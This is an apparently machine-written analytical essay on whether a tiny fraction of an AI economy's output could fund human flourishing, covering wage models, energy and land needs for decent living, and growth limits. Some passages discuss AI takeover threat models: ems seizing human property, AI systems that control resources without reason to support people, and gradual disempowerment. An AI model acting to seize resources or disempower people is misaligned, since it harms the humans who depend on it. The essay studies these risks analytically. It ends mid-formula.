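# Whether a tiny fraction of an AI economy's output is enough for human flourishing

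## The argument and the steps for judging it

An AI economy is one in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, including running firms and building more machines. No country has such an economy yet, but economists, philosophers and AI companies have begun to ask how people would live in one. A common answer is that people need a limited amount of food, housing, energy and care, while an AI economy might grow to thousands or millions of times the size of today's economy. Keeping everyone comfortable would then take a tiny fraction of total output, and some writers conclude that it would be cheap and so likely to happen.

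Two quantities recur in this debate. The *human bill* is the total energy, land, materials and services needed to keep humanity at a stated standard of living. Part of it is the *habitat cost*, the resources needed to keep Earth livable (sunlight, air, climate, land), as distinct from the power and goods people consume. The *human share* is the human bill as a fraction of total money output, energy or another physical resource, so a figure for the share means little unless the denominator is specified.

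### Why wages might stop supporting people

Most people today get most of their income by selling their labor. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy in which computing power can do every kind of work and keeps growing without limit. Nobody there pays a person more than it would cost to do the same job with computers, so wages hit a cap while output keeps rising, and labor's share of income converges to zero. Total wages still end up no lower than before the machines came, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. (Restrepo, an economist at Yale, discloses a seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.)

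The reassurance about wages can fail because land and energy are scarce too. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, adds a fixed amount of land to a standard production function. Doubling both workers and machines then less than doubles output, and pay per worker falls unless technology improves fast enough to compensate. Hunger used to set a floor on wages, because when workers starved, the survivors' wages recovered. The floor for a machine worker is the price of its energy, which may be far lower. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that human wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

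Some jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell explains that if people eventually tire of everything machines can make, even a mild taste for human performers could raise labor's share of income. He doubts that it will, because inventors keep adding goods that nobody has tired of yet. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that singers would collect all income once everybody had enough horses, cheese and yurts, but a thousand years later nearly all spending still goes on things other than singing.

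Current statistics do not settle the matter, because most of the fall in the American labor share happened long before anyone could automate general work. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the share falling from 66.2 percent in late 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* reports a further drop. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco's view that even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

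The labor share is what people earn by working, while the human share also includes what they receive from property, state transfers, or somebody's goodwill. A person who earns nothing by working can still live very well on any of these, and the optimistic argument depends on whether at least one of them would actually provide for people.

### The argument in six steps

1. Human needs are bounded: a finite human bill covers a good life for everybody.

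2. The output of AI systems grows enormously.

3. So the human share becomes tiny.

4. Whoever controls the resources will pay a cost that small.

5. Nothing later stops the payment.

6. So humanity flourishes.

If human needs are bounded and output is enormous, meeting those needs takes only a tiny share of output, provided their cost grows more slowly than the economy. Trammell's example of the Mongolians shows why this condition matters. They would have listed their needs as horses and yurts, but no number of either can make up for a lack of antibiotics. Testing the argument therefore requires first specifying a standard of living and whether it rises over time.

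Whether anyone pays, and keeps paying, depends on how the payers behave, which the division can't establish. The last step also rests on an unstated judgment that people who are well supplied are flourishing, even if they no longer run anything.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give the sharpest numerical version of the argument in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They imagine digital minds that get far more well-being than people do from each unit of resources, and compare three ways of dividing the world: everything to humans, everything to the digital minds, or 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human standpoint it may be "90+% as desirable" as humans keeping everything, because the economy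 would be so large. They offer the split as a compromise worth aiming for rather than a forecast, and they think keeping it stable is the harder problem.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach the 90 percent figure. Presumably they are relying on diminishing returns, since an extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The post also notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that a very advanced society might invent expensive new ways of living well, in which case people with 0.01 percent would be missing a good deal. The figure is best read as an intuition, but the six-step argument can work without it, because a life can fall far short of the best one available and still be better than any life today.

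### Shares, amounts and opportunity cost

Suppose supporting humans takes 100 units of energy a year and the whole economy uses 10,000, so the human share is 1 percent. If the economy grows a thousandfold and people still receive 100 units, their share drops to 0.001 percent but their lives don't change. If they had held a claim to a fixed 1 percent instead, they would now receive 100,000 units. The same drop in share can therefore be described as people staying exactly as well off as they were, or as their missing out on nearly all of the growth.

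Whoever provides the 100 units may also consider their *opportunity cost*, the value of the best alternative use given up. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains one human life for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the 100 units that support 10 billion people could support 1.2 trillion digital minds. That is an enormous number of minds to forgo, but only 0.001 percent of the 120 quadrillion that the whole economy could support. A provider who compares the 100 units with its total wealth will think them trivial, but one who considers what else those resources could do may not.

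### What the optimists have claimed

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked on this scenario for many years. His version involves brain emulations, or "ems", which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains. In 2011 he and his colleague Bryan Caplan agreed on a forecast, which Caplan reported in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. Biological humans, by then a tiny fraction of all humanlike beings, might well keep a high average standard of living, while most of our descendants would live near subsistence. This fraction refers to population and does not directly measure output. Caplan summarized the forecast as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who expected growing plenty, and Thomas Malthus, who expected population to push incomes down to the minimum. On this view, wages collapse for both groups, but people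 also own land, capital and robots.

The forecast depends on that last clause, and critics challenged it. Readers of Econlib (2011) asked who would own the robots and how people without land would pay rent. ThinkProgress's *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* rephrased the slogan as Simon for capital and Malthus for labor.

Hanson repeated the optimistic half five years later. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said all humans would have to retire quickly, but "collectively, humans are rich and get richer fast". This describes humans' total wealth and leaves open how it would be distributed. In the same interview he advised making sure everyone has assets or insurance in advance, which suggests he did not expect people without them to be supported automatically. He also thought the era of ems might last only a year or two, and did not claim to know what would follow.

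In a 2016 Econlib review of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, Caplan disputed Hanson's description of humans as marginalized. He argued that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginal, because they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. Who is right depends on whether owners who do none of the work keep control. If they stay rich but lose most of their influence over the economy, their position is called *relative disempowerment*. *Absolute disempowerment* is worse, because people can no longer secure basic needs even though total output is large.

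His other criticism was that the owners might lose their property. Hanson hoped that shared legal institutions and social ties would restrain the ems from taking it. But ems would typically run about a thousand times faster than people, so many generations of them would pass in a single human year. If each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing what humans own, the chance that this happens at least once in a hundred generations is 1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup>, or about 40 percent.

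In a follow-up exchange on Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and few guarantees, and that humans could own most of the em world "for a while". Caplan himself did not believe in the danger, because he expected people to select ems for docility. Caplan's 0.5 percent is an invented number, and the calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent, which would be wrong if respect for human property became a habit. Compounding is still a serious problem for the claim that nothing later stops the payment. To keep the risk to 1 percent per human year, each of those hundred generations would need a failure rate of about one in ten thousand.

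In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), from the company Mechanize, make a more recent and more optimistic version of the argument. They accept that wages will probably collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but argue that most people will still become much richer through investments, rents and government transfers. Humans would be a "tiny elite" with a vast AI workforce. They compare this to Qatar, where migrants make up roughly 94 percent of the workforce and citizens receive minimum pensions of over $5,700 a month. The comparison depends on the migrants having no say over who receives the money, and trillions of capable machines might not stay in that position.

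The essay also calculates that if American GDP rose tenfold and tax revenue rose with it, the government could pay every adult over $150,000 a year. With roughly 270 million adults, that comes to some $40 trillion, or about 13 percent of an economy ten times the present $30 trillion or so. This is a generous welfare state, but its share of output is much more than a tiny fraction. The share becomes tiny only if the economy grows by several more factors of ten while the payments stay the same.

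Mechanize has a commercial interest in the answer. It says on its website that it sells the leading AI labs simulated work environments for training AI models, and that its long-term goal is to enable the automation of all valuable work. The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply.

### Who would pay

The *payer* is whoever controls the resources and must give up the human share. Human owners, a state, and AI systems acting for themselves are very different payers, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

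If people own the machines, an owner pays her own bill out of her income. She needs her property to stay hers, but she does not need the human share to be tiny or anyone to be kind. The argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that nothing later stops the payment. But many people own very little. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay he wrote with Dwarkesh Patel (an investor in Mechanize), Trammell reports that 42 percent of Americans held no stock in 2022 and that about a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own. About half the wealth of the poorer half of the country is in housing, which he expects to gain little from automation. Barnett and colleagues reply that even small holdings will probably fund a comfortable retirement. They concede that people with nothing but their wages might starve, though they rate the risk as quite small for citizens of rich democracies.

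The obvious way to support people without property is for a state to tax the machines. Because the share needed is small, a low tax rate would be enough, but the state must still be willing to levy the tax and able to collect it. Trammell thinks redistribution should become easier because nobody would need high pay as a reason to work hard, but harder because capital can move between countries. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries and sends all new investment to the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, the holdings there take around a decade to reach double those in the other country. At a 100 percent return, they take less than a year.

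Land and natural resources cannot be moved, but they bring in only about 5 percent of world income, which he thinks is too little to contain inequality. Supporting people at a fixed cost would take much less than containing inequality, however, so 5 percent of an enormous economy might be plenty for that.

The case for the state has two gaps. A government usually looks after its own citizens, and a poor country with few machines has little to tax, so without transfers across borders, whether people flourish would depend largely on where they are born. Humans may also have to share the tax revenue with digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiply quickly and have an equal right to a basic income, an equal payment to everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive.

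If AI systems control the resources themselves, no shareholder or voter secures the payment, and the argument needs every one of its premises. The systems must have some reason of their own to pay, because a low cost is not in itself a reason. Humans could also pass through these cases in sequence, beginning as owners, coming to depend on states, and ending up dependent on AI systems, so a convincing defense of the first arrangement would not cover the last.

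### The order of the tests

The first step in judging the argument is to estimate how much energy, land and material good lives require. The next is to work out what share of an AI economy's output that would take, and what else the same resources could produce. The amount may grow if the population rises or people alter themselves in ways that take many resources to maintain. The question of who would willingly provide the resources comes next, because nobody can say whether a provider would agree without knowing roughly how much is needed. A willing provider could later change its mind, so the next step is to ask whether law could hold it to its commitment. Competition also matters, since a provider that keeps its promises may lose ground to rivals that made none. If the support survived all of that, the last step would be to ask whether a comfortable life on the edge of an economy that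 other minds run is a good outcome for humanity.

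## How much energy, land and material good human lives need

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need about 800 gigawatts, which is about the lowest estimate of human energy needs anyone could propose. The figures appear in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everybody. They can accept a low figure because they expect that an AI would not provide even that much.

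A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) assumes a diet of 2,000 to 2,150 kilocalories a day, or 97 to 104 watts. This figure leaves out the sunlight that grew the food and the energy for everything else people use.

### Sunlight and climate

Plants store very little of the light that reaches them. A field crop typically captures 1 percent or less of a year's sunshine, people eat only part of the plant, and livestock burn off most of the energy in their feed. Land figures give an idea of how much light this takes. Vélez-Henao, Streeck and colleagues (2026), in *Water, land, materials, and emissions for providing decent living standards*, estimate that a modest but decent life for the 7.3 billion people alive in 2015 would occupy about 20 million square kilometers, or roughly 2,700 square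 meters each. Averaged over day, night and the seasons, about 180 watts of sunlight fall on a square meter of ground. One person's land therefore receives close to 500,000 watts, about 5,000 times the energy in that person's food. (Some of the land grows timber and fiber, so the ratio for food alone is somewhat lower.)

Crops also need rain and tolerable temperatures, which depend on sunlight falling on the rest of the planet. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, or about 173,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). That is more than 200,000 times the 800 gigawatts that 8 billion human bodies use.

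Sunlight reaches Earth for free today, but letting it through would have an opportunity cost once somebody could use it for something else. A *Dyson swarm*, a hypothetical mass of solar collectors around the Sun that captures most of its light, would leave Earth dark unless its builders kept a gap open. According to If Anyone Builds It, keeping that gap open is physically possible but awkward. Collectors closer to the Sun would ordinarily orbit faster than Earth, so the gap would not stay lined up with the planet by itself. The collectors would also give off infrared heat, which would cook Earth unless the builders aimed it elsewhere.

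### What counts as a need

The best estimates for housing, transport, health care and the rest come from researchers who study how much energy it would take to end poverty. Most of them start from *Decent Living Standards* (Rao and Min, 2017), which proposes a list of the goods that people everywhere require, whatever else they want from life.

To get on the list, an item must help meet a basic need without stopping anyone else from meeting theirs. It must also be either the only way to meet some need or the way that an overwhelming majority prefers in every country where people can obtain and afford it. Television could qualify because most people prefer it, even though newspapers carry the same news. Alcohol fails, however popular it is, because it damages health. People disagree about diets, so the list specifies nutrients and leaves the choice of foods to each community.

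The resulting list covers food and the means to cook and chill it, housing at a comfortable temperature, lighting, water, waste collection, clothing, hospitals, schools, phones, computers and transport. This is a good deal more than subsistence, but because the list is based on what nearly everybody prefers, it depends on when it was written; nobody would have included a laptop in 1960.

### From a list of needs to a number of watts

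Millward-Hopkins and colleagues decide how much of each item is enough, multiply that amount by the energy needed to supply one unit with the most efficient technology available, and add up the results. For clothing, they allow each person 4 kilograms of new clothes a year at 100 megajoules per kilogram, or 400 megajoules. Washing 80 kilograms of laundry a year at 2.4 megajoules per kilogram adds 192 megajoules. Together, these average about 19 watts per person.

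The housing allowance is 15 square meters of floor space per person in a household of four. Each person gets 50 liters of water a day, 20 of them hot, and travels between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometers a year, depending on how densely people live. Everyone over ten has a phone, and each household has one laptop.

The total energy needed ranges from 13 to 18.4 gigajoules per person a year across 119 countries. The global mean is 15.3, equivalent to a steady 485 watts. Food production and transport take about 3 gigajoules each, and housing, health care and hygiene about 1.5 each. Clothing, education and communications take nearly 2 combined. The remaining 3 go to power supply infrastructure, shops and freight.

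These numbers depend on ambitious assumptions. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues replace the world's entire building stock with advanced low-energy buildings and allow little private driving or flying. With smaller households, more meat, more living space and more flying, the mean rises to about 24 gigajoules. With less advanced technology it rises to 26, and with both changes to about 40, or nearly 1,300 watts. They also warn that such models tend to give estimates that are too low, because a researcher is more likely to forget an essential item than to count one twice.

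Kikstra, Mastrucci and colleagues (2021), in *Decent living gaps and energy needs around the world*, start from household surveys and the shortages people face now. They estimate that decent living for everybody would take 156 exajoules a year after 2040, or about 4.9 terawatts. (An exajoule is a billion gigajoules.) Their total is close to the 149 exajoules a year that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues had estimated for 2050. Building the missing homes, roads and other infrastructure would take another 290 exajoules, spread over the years before 2040.

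The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both groups use Rao and Min's list and Rao worked on both studies. Their breakdowns of energy use also differ a lot. Kikstra's group attributes almost half of the energy to mobility, according to Carbon Brief's *Energy needed to eradicate poverty ‘compatible with climate goals’* (2021), compared with about a fifth in the other model. The same article gives a range of 9 to 36 gigajoules per person, with the highest needs in rich temperate countries. A review of 96 studies, *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), also finds that estimates vary most for transport.

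Newer modeling gives a somewhat higher share of world energy. *Ending poverty without compromising climate goals*, a summary from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), puts the requirement at around one-third of global energy in scenarios less than two decades away. In the University of Leeds' *Securing decent living standards for all while cutting energy use*, researcher Jefim Vogel says that no country comes close to providing decent living standards for everyone at sustainable levels of energy use. The figure of 485 watts is therefore an estimate of what engineers think is possible, and a cautious reader might double or triple it.

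### The bill at four standards

The table compares four standards of living. The first row gives the energy in food. The other rows give *final energy*, which is the electricity and fuel that reach users, and exclude the energy in the food itself.

| Standard | Gigajoules per person a year | Watts per person | Total for 8 billion | Total for 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metabolism | 3.2 | 100 | 0.8 terawatts | 1 terawatt |
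| Decent living | 15.3 | 485 | 3.9 terawatts | 4.8 terawatts |
| Today's world average | 54 | 1,700 | 14 terawatts | 17 terawatts |
| Rich-country life | 200 | 6,300 | 51 terawatts | 63 terawatts |

The world average comes from *New demand goals for energy and climate resilience* (Bento, Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2026), which puts final energy use in 2023 at 445 exajoules for 8.2 billion people. This total covers the whole economy, including factories, offices and data centers, so it is larger than what households use directly.

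Official totals for energy supply are higher because they include the energy that power stations and engines waste. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts total supply in 2025 above 600 exajoules, or about 19 terawatts. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports the International Energy Agency's figure as 655 exajoules. Agencies convert sources such as solar power into an equivalent amount of fuel in different ways, so their totals can differ even when they agree on how much electricity people used.

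The 200 gigajoules for a rich country is the level Millward-Hopkins and colleagues show for the heaviest users in 2011. People in most rich countries use less, so the bottom row is a generous estimate. Where income per head exceeds $15,000, consumption is about 2 to 15 times the decent living figure. Vélez (2025), in *Providing decent living standards for all is possible*, gives 3 to 7 times as the common range for resource use in wealthy nations.

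All four totals assume that people divide the energy equally, which they don't. In the data that Bento and colleagues use, the top 1.7 percent of people consume a third of all the energy, each using more than 300 gigajoules a year. If such inequality persisted, bringing the poorest people up to a decent standard would take a far larger total. Vélez-Henao and colleagues give South Africa as an extreme example. If the country kept its present inequality in energy use, raising its poorest tenth to decent living would require average consumption of about seven times the decent living level. Applied to the whole world, that multiple would turn 485 watts into about 3,400, twice today's average. Someone who provides resources to humanity as a whole therefore can't work out how much it would take to end poverty without knowing how people will share them.

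Giving 10 billion people a rich life rather than a decent one would take about 58 terawatts more power. That is large in human terms, but only about 0.03% of the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that Earth intercepts. If the total includes the energy needed to keep the planet as it is, that energy makes up nearly all of it at any of these standards of living.

### Land and materials

Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate how much land 7.3 billion people need for decent living. Their estimate scales to about 22 million square kilometers for 8 billion people and 27 million for 10 billion. Agriculture now uses roughly 48 million, about a third of the world's land, and most of it is pasture. A decent diet for everybody would therefore need much less land than agriculture uses today, though the need per person varies from about 1,400 square meters in some countries to 6,600 in others. Decent living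 would require about 38 percent of the water the world now consumes.

Decent living for everyone would take 24 billion tonnes of materials a year, including metal ores, building stone, fuels and crops, according to the same study. That is 3.3 tonnes per person. At that rate, 8 billion people would need about 26 billion tonnes a year and 10 billion would need about 33 billion. The world extracted 91 billion tonnes in 2015, or 12.5 tonnes per person, and Americans use around 30 tonnes each. At the American rate, 10 billion people would need 300 billion tonnes a year, more than three times the 2015 total.

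These material figures are probably too low, because the researchers count school and hospital buildings but leave out desks, medical instruments and the servers that run communications networks. The rich-country total would be hard to supply from Earth by present methods. *Prosperity within limits* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, concludes that a rapid switch to clean energy would not be enough for countries to converge within ecological limits, and that people would also have to consume more modestly. No AI economy mines asteroids yet, but one that did might escape that limit.

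### What technology could shrink

Some of the energy savings need no new science. In the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember notes that about two-thirds of the world's energy supply ends up as waste heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of one that burns fuel. Better construction also saves energy. In Millward-Hopkins and colleagues' model, homes with less advanced construction take about four times as much energy per square meter to heat and cool.

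Clean electricity also cuts the demand for materials, because coal is itself a mined material. With 2015 technology, a decent life in South Africa would take 16 tonnes of materials per person a year, the most of any country that Vélez-Henao and colleagues examined. Coal-heavy electricity accounts for three-quarters of this, and switching to low-carbon power would remove most of that share. If people already eat modestly, halving their meat consumption would save only about 6 percent of the land and 3 percent of the materials.

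Recycling matters most for long-lasting things such as buildings, infrastructure and durable goods. Vélez-Henao and colleagues estimate that each person needs a standing stock of 26 to 29 tonnes of these. The material needed each year to maintain a stock is its size divided by its lifetime, so 28 tonnes that last 50 years need 0.56 tonnes of replacements a year, and half as much if they last a century. If builders recover most of the old material, they need to mine very little, though they still need energy to process the recovered material.

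The need for farmland could fall the most. If factories could make food from electricity, perhaps with microbes that live on hydrogen, and a tenth of the electricity ended up as food energy, feeding one person would take 1,000 watts. Solar panels that convert a fifth of the sunlight could supply this from about 28 square meters, compared with the roughly 2,700 that a decent life requires now. The energy needed for a decent life would triple, to around 1,500 watts, while most of the land would no longer be needed. The 10 percent efficiency is only an illustration, but even at 1 percent, 280 square meters of panels would be enough.

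Other needs are much harder to reduce. Architects can stack homes on top of each other, and a good apartment may suit people as well as a house, but people who want open space need land. If someone wants to stay in the valley where her family has always lived, no amount of energy can produce a substitute. Efficiency also cannot fit the same wild forest onto less land, because a forest a tenth of the size holds fewer species and no longer supports animals that range widely.

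Technology that lets people live on fewer resources could also make Earth easier to give up. Once people can live on factory food in sealed habitats, their survival no longer depends on the 173,000 terawatts of sunlight that reach the planet. A provider that cares only about keeping humans alive and comfortable might then supply a few terawatts and use the rest of the sunlight for something else. The energy needed to maintain Earth as a habitat would still count as a human need only if somebody valued oceans, forests and familiar places for more than their help in growing food. Whether to include that energy therefore depends partly on what a good life contains.

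### Whether material needs add up to a good life

Rao and Min describe the items on their list as "instrumental (but not sufficient)" for physical and, to an extent, social wellbeing, so a person could own all of them and still be miserable. They include the means of social contact, such as a phone, but cannot include relationships. They leave out dignity and psychological wellbeing because they do not think these rely on material conditions.

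So the list cannot show that people who have everything on it are flourishing, but the parts it leaves out may not require more energy, land or material. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that once people have met their basic needs, their relationships predict their wellbeing much better than additional consumption does. Friendship requires hardly any energy beyond what friends use to meet. If most of what the list omits is like this, flourishing would require few resources beyond those needed for the list itself.

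O'Neill and colleagues also argue that an economy should aim to meet several separate thresholds at once, because a surplus of one thing does not make up for a lack of another. A single total can hide such a lack. Six thousand watts will not give a lonely person company, or a sick person a treatment that nobody provides. O'Neill and colleagues advocate post-growth economics, which opposes the pursuit of GDP growth in wealthy countries. The evidence on consumption is also limited, because it can only cover goods that already exist. Trammell's Mongolians, who could not want antibiotics because none existed, might have reported that more goods did little for them.

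The assumption that dignity requires no resources is more doubtful. Rao and Min cite the economist Amartya Sen's view that avoiding shame and keeping self-respect may depend heavily on culture. Culture here includes what the neighbors have. Fifteen square meters per person may be respectable where everybody has the same but humiliating where most people have a hundred. If self-respect works like this, the resources needed for a decent life rise with the consumption of the richest humans, and equality among people would help the poor as much as a larger total supply of resources. A loss of standing relative to AI systems would be a different problem, which more energy could not fix.

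Rao and Min's list also has a gap concerning nature. One of their sources, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, includes living with other species. Rao and Min interpret this mainly as learning about the world, and their list includes schools but no forests. Someone who takes Nussbaum more literally would add wild land, but would have no obvious way to calculate how much is enough.

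All this is a reason to judge the optimistic argument by a generous standard. Studies that Millward-Hopkins and colleagues cite find that social outcomes such as life expectancy improve little once a country uses more than 100 to 150 gigajoules per person, counting conversion losses. According to Bento and colleagues, most proposed upper limits on personal energy use fall between 60 and 150 gigajoules of final energy, and the highest is 221. The rich-country figure of 200 gigajoules is close to that maximum. If 63 terawatts for 10 billion people, plus Earth's sunlight, is a tiny share of an AI economy, then lower standards will be too. The decent living figure is more useful as a floor, since a person who receives much less will lack something that nearly everybody needs.

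## How large a share that is as the AI economy grows

Keeping everyone at today's average standard of living takes nearly everything the world now produces, so the share of output needed to support people can become tiny only if the economy grows. How small it gets depends on how much faster output grows than the cost of supporting people, and on how large output is when growth stops.

### How fast the share falls

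Let *s*(0) be the human share today, *h* the growth rate of the human bill and *g* the growth rate of output. If both rates stay constant, the share after *t* years is

*s*(*t*) = *s*(0) · exp((*h* − *g*)*t*)

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The formula comes from dividing a bill that grows as exp(*ht*) by an output that grows as exp(*gt*). These are continuous rates, so growth of 30 percent a year corresponds to *g* = ln 1.3, or 0.262, and growth of 3 percent to 0.0296.

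If the bill is fixed and equal to all of today's output (*s*(0) = 1 and *h* = 0), its share falls to 1 percent once output has grown a hundredfold. That takes about 18 years at 30 percent annual growth and about 156 years at 3 percent.

The cost of human flourishing may well grow too. If the population rises by 1 percent a year and each person's standard of living by 2 percent, the cost grows by about 3 percent a year. The share still falls to 1 percent in about 20 years if output grows by 30 percent a year, but it doesn't fall if output grows by only 3 percent.

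The cost can also start out larger than the whole economy. Binder (2026) estimates in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that giving everyone the life of a wealthy American would take more than ten times the world's present physical output. If output grew 30 percent a year, that cost would take at least 26 years to fall to 1 percent of output.

### Food for everyone or comfort for everyone

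Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argued that keeping everyone physically alive would take only a tiny fraction of a powerful AI economy's resources. He was commenting on a post about gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people lose influence little by little as machines replace them. A critic in the comments doubted his claim because the energy and land that support one person could instead support a lot of machine work of greater value. Greenblatt replied that feeding all humans costs about 1 percent of world GDP now and would take a smaller share as GDP rose. The critic answered that feeding people is a low bar, and that letting them live as comfortably as today would take more like 100 percent of GDP, setting aside future growth.

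Greenblatt's figure is plausible for very basic food. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, quotes an International Monetary Fund forecast of about $209 trillion for world output in 2025. One percent of that is roughly 70 cents per person a day, which might buy enough flour, oil and beans but not the diets most people eat. The critic's figure is about right too. Binder says that people consume around four-fifths of what the economy produces and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

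Greenblatt and the critic were pricing different standards of living, and growth would eventually bring the share of GDP needed for the higher one down to Greenblatt's 1 percent. After 18 years of 30 percent annual growth, today's comforts would take the share that basic food takes now, and basic food would take about one part in 10,000. But after three years, today's comforts would still take about 45 percent. The critic had this early period in mind, and agreed that the cost of keeping people alive would become negligible at some point. Greenblatt was defending only the claim about survival.

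### How fast an AI economy could grow

The world economy usually grows by around 3 percent a year, so 30 percent would be a drastic change. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. In a widely cited estimate, the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu puts the gain at only about 1 percent of American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate assumes AI will barely improve on its 2023 abilities. He thinks forecasts of slow growth amount to forecasts that full automation won't happen.

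Carl Shulman explains in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* that full automation would matter so much because growth would no longer be limited by the number of workers. A new factory is worth little today without people to staff it, and the number of people grows slowly. If robots and AI systems can staff factories and also build more robots, chips and factories, the growth rate depends on how long the whole industrial system takes to copy itself. Living things can copy themselves quickly; duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in a couple of days.

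Shulman also reasons from prices. An AI chip that costs about $30,000 performs roughly as many calculations per second as a human brain. A worker paid $100 an hour earns $30,000 in 300 hours, so a chip that could do that worker's job would soon earn enough to buy another chip. The best solar panels take longer, around two-thirds of a year, to generate the energy used to make them, but Shulman expects roughly another tenfold improvement, which would let the energy supply double in about a month. In the interview, he said such a transition would more likely than not begin within 20 years.

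Duckweed is a weak guide to an economy that has to manufacture chips. Binder's calculation instead uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each one holds. From these, Binder computes the fastest rate at which all the industries together could reproduce themselves if robots did the work and production methods stayed as they were in 2017.

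With one industry, the growth rate is easy to calculate. If it takes $1.50 of equipment to make $1 of goods a year, after paying for materials and repairs, and all the goods become new equipment, the stock of equipment grows by 1/1.5, or 67 percent, a year. With 400 industries, each depends on others, as steelmakers need machinery and machine builders need steel, so Binder looks for the mix that lets them all grow together at the highest possible rate.

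If labor cost nothing and factories ran around the clock except for maintenance, this growth rate would be 0.85 a year. Paying for robots and chips lowers it to 0.79, costlier mining and energy lower it to 0.70, and construction delays lower it to 0.59, which means doubling every 14 months. With no downtime, the final figure is 0.95, or doubling every nine months. Both figures assume that nobody consumes anything. When Binder lets people consume part of the output, doubling takes about 2.2 years with maintenance downtime and 1.2 years without it.

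New technology could speed this up. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that light, short-lived solar panels could reproduce their own power supply within weeks, although the long supply chains for chips and robots might hold back everything else. Growth would be slower at first because the economy starts with few robots and machine tools. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, and another two to double again.

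Supporting people slows growth at first, because what they consume can't be invested in more machines. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and would double every year if it invested everything, but people consume a fixed 80 units. Only the surplus, initially 20 units, can be invested. It doubles each year, so total output is 120 after one year, 160 after two and 240 after three. The 80 units fall to 1 percent of output after about 8.6 years, compared with 6.3 if output had doubled every year from the start. Whoever supports people might accept a delay of about two years if they had no rivals, but might not if they did, since a two-year lead in such an economy means four times the production, as Binder points out.

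*How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. According to a note introducing a repost of the interview, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. That is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast factories could multiply, but not when anyone will automate the remaining tasks or whether governments will allow the construction.

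### Where the growth would stop

Exponential growth ends when something runs out, and the human share then stops falling. In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate when energy use would reach several physical limits, starting from present world use of 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts.

Twenty terawatts is a convenient figure for the energy humans need, because it covers all of the world's current energy use, including losses in engines and power stations. The table compares it with three possible ceilings on total energy use. Years are counted from today, assuming that total use grows steadily at the stated rate.

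| Ceiling | Power available | Share taken by 20 terawatts | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent growth | Years if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs | 1,200 terawatts | 1.6 percent | 139 | 16 | 6 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 terawatts | about 1 in 10,000 | 307 | 35 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion terawatts | about 5 in 100 trillion | 1,034 | 117 | 44 |

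The rich-country standard for 10 billion people, 63 terawatts, would make each share about three times as large.

### The heat limit on Earth

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, however clean the source, and Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The amount it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. If *q* is waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight Earth absorbs, the calculation by Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, gives a warming of

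Δ*T* = *T*<sub>0</sub> × ((1 + *q*)<sup>1/4</sup> − 1)

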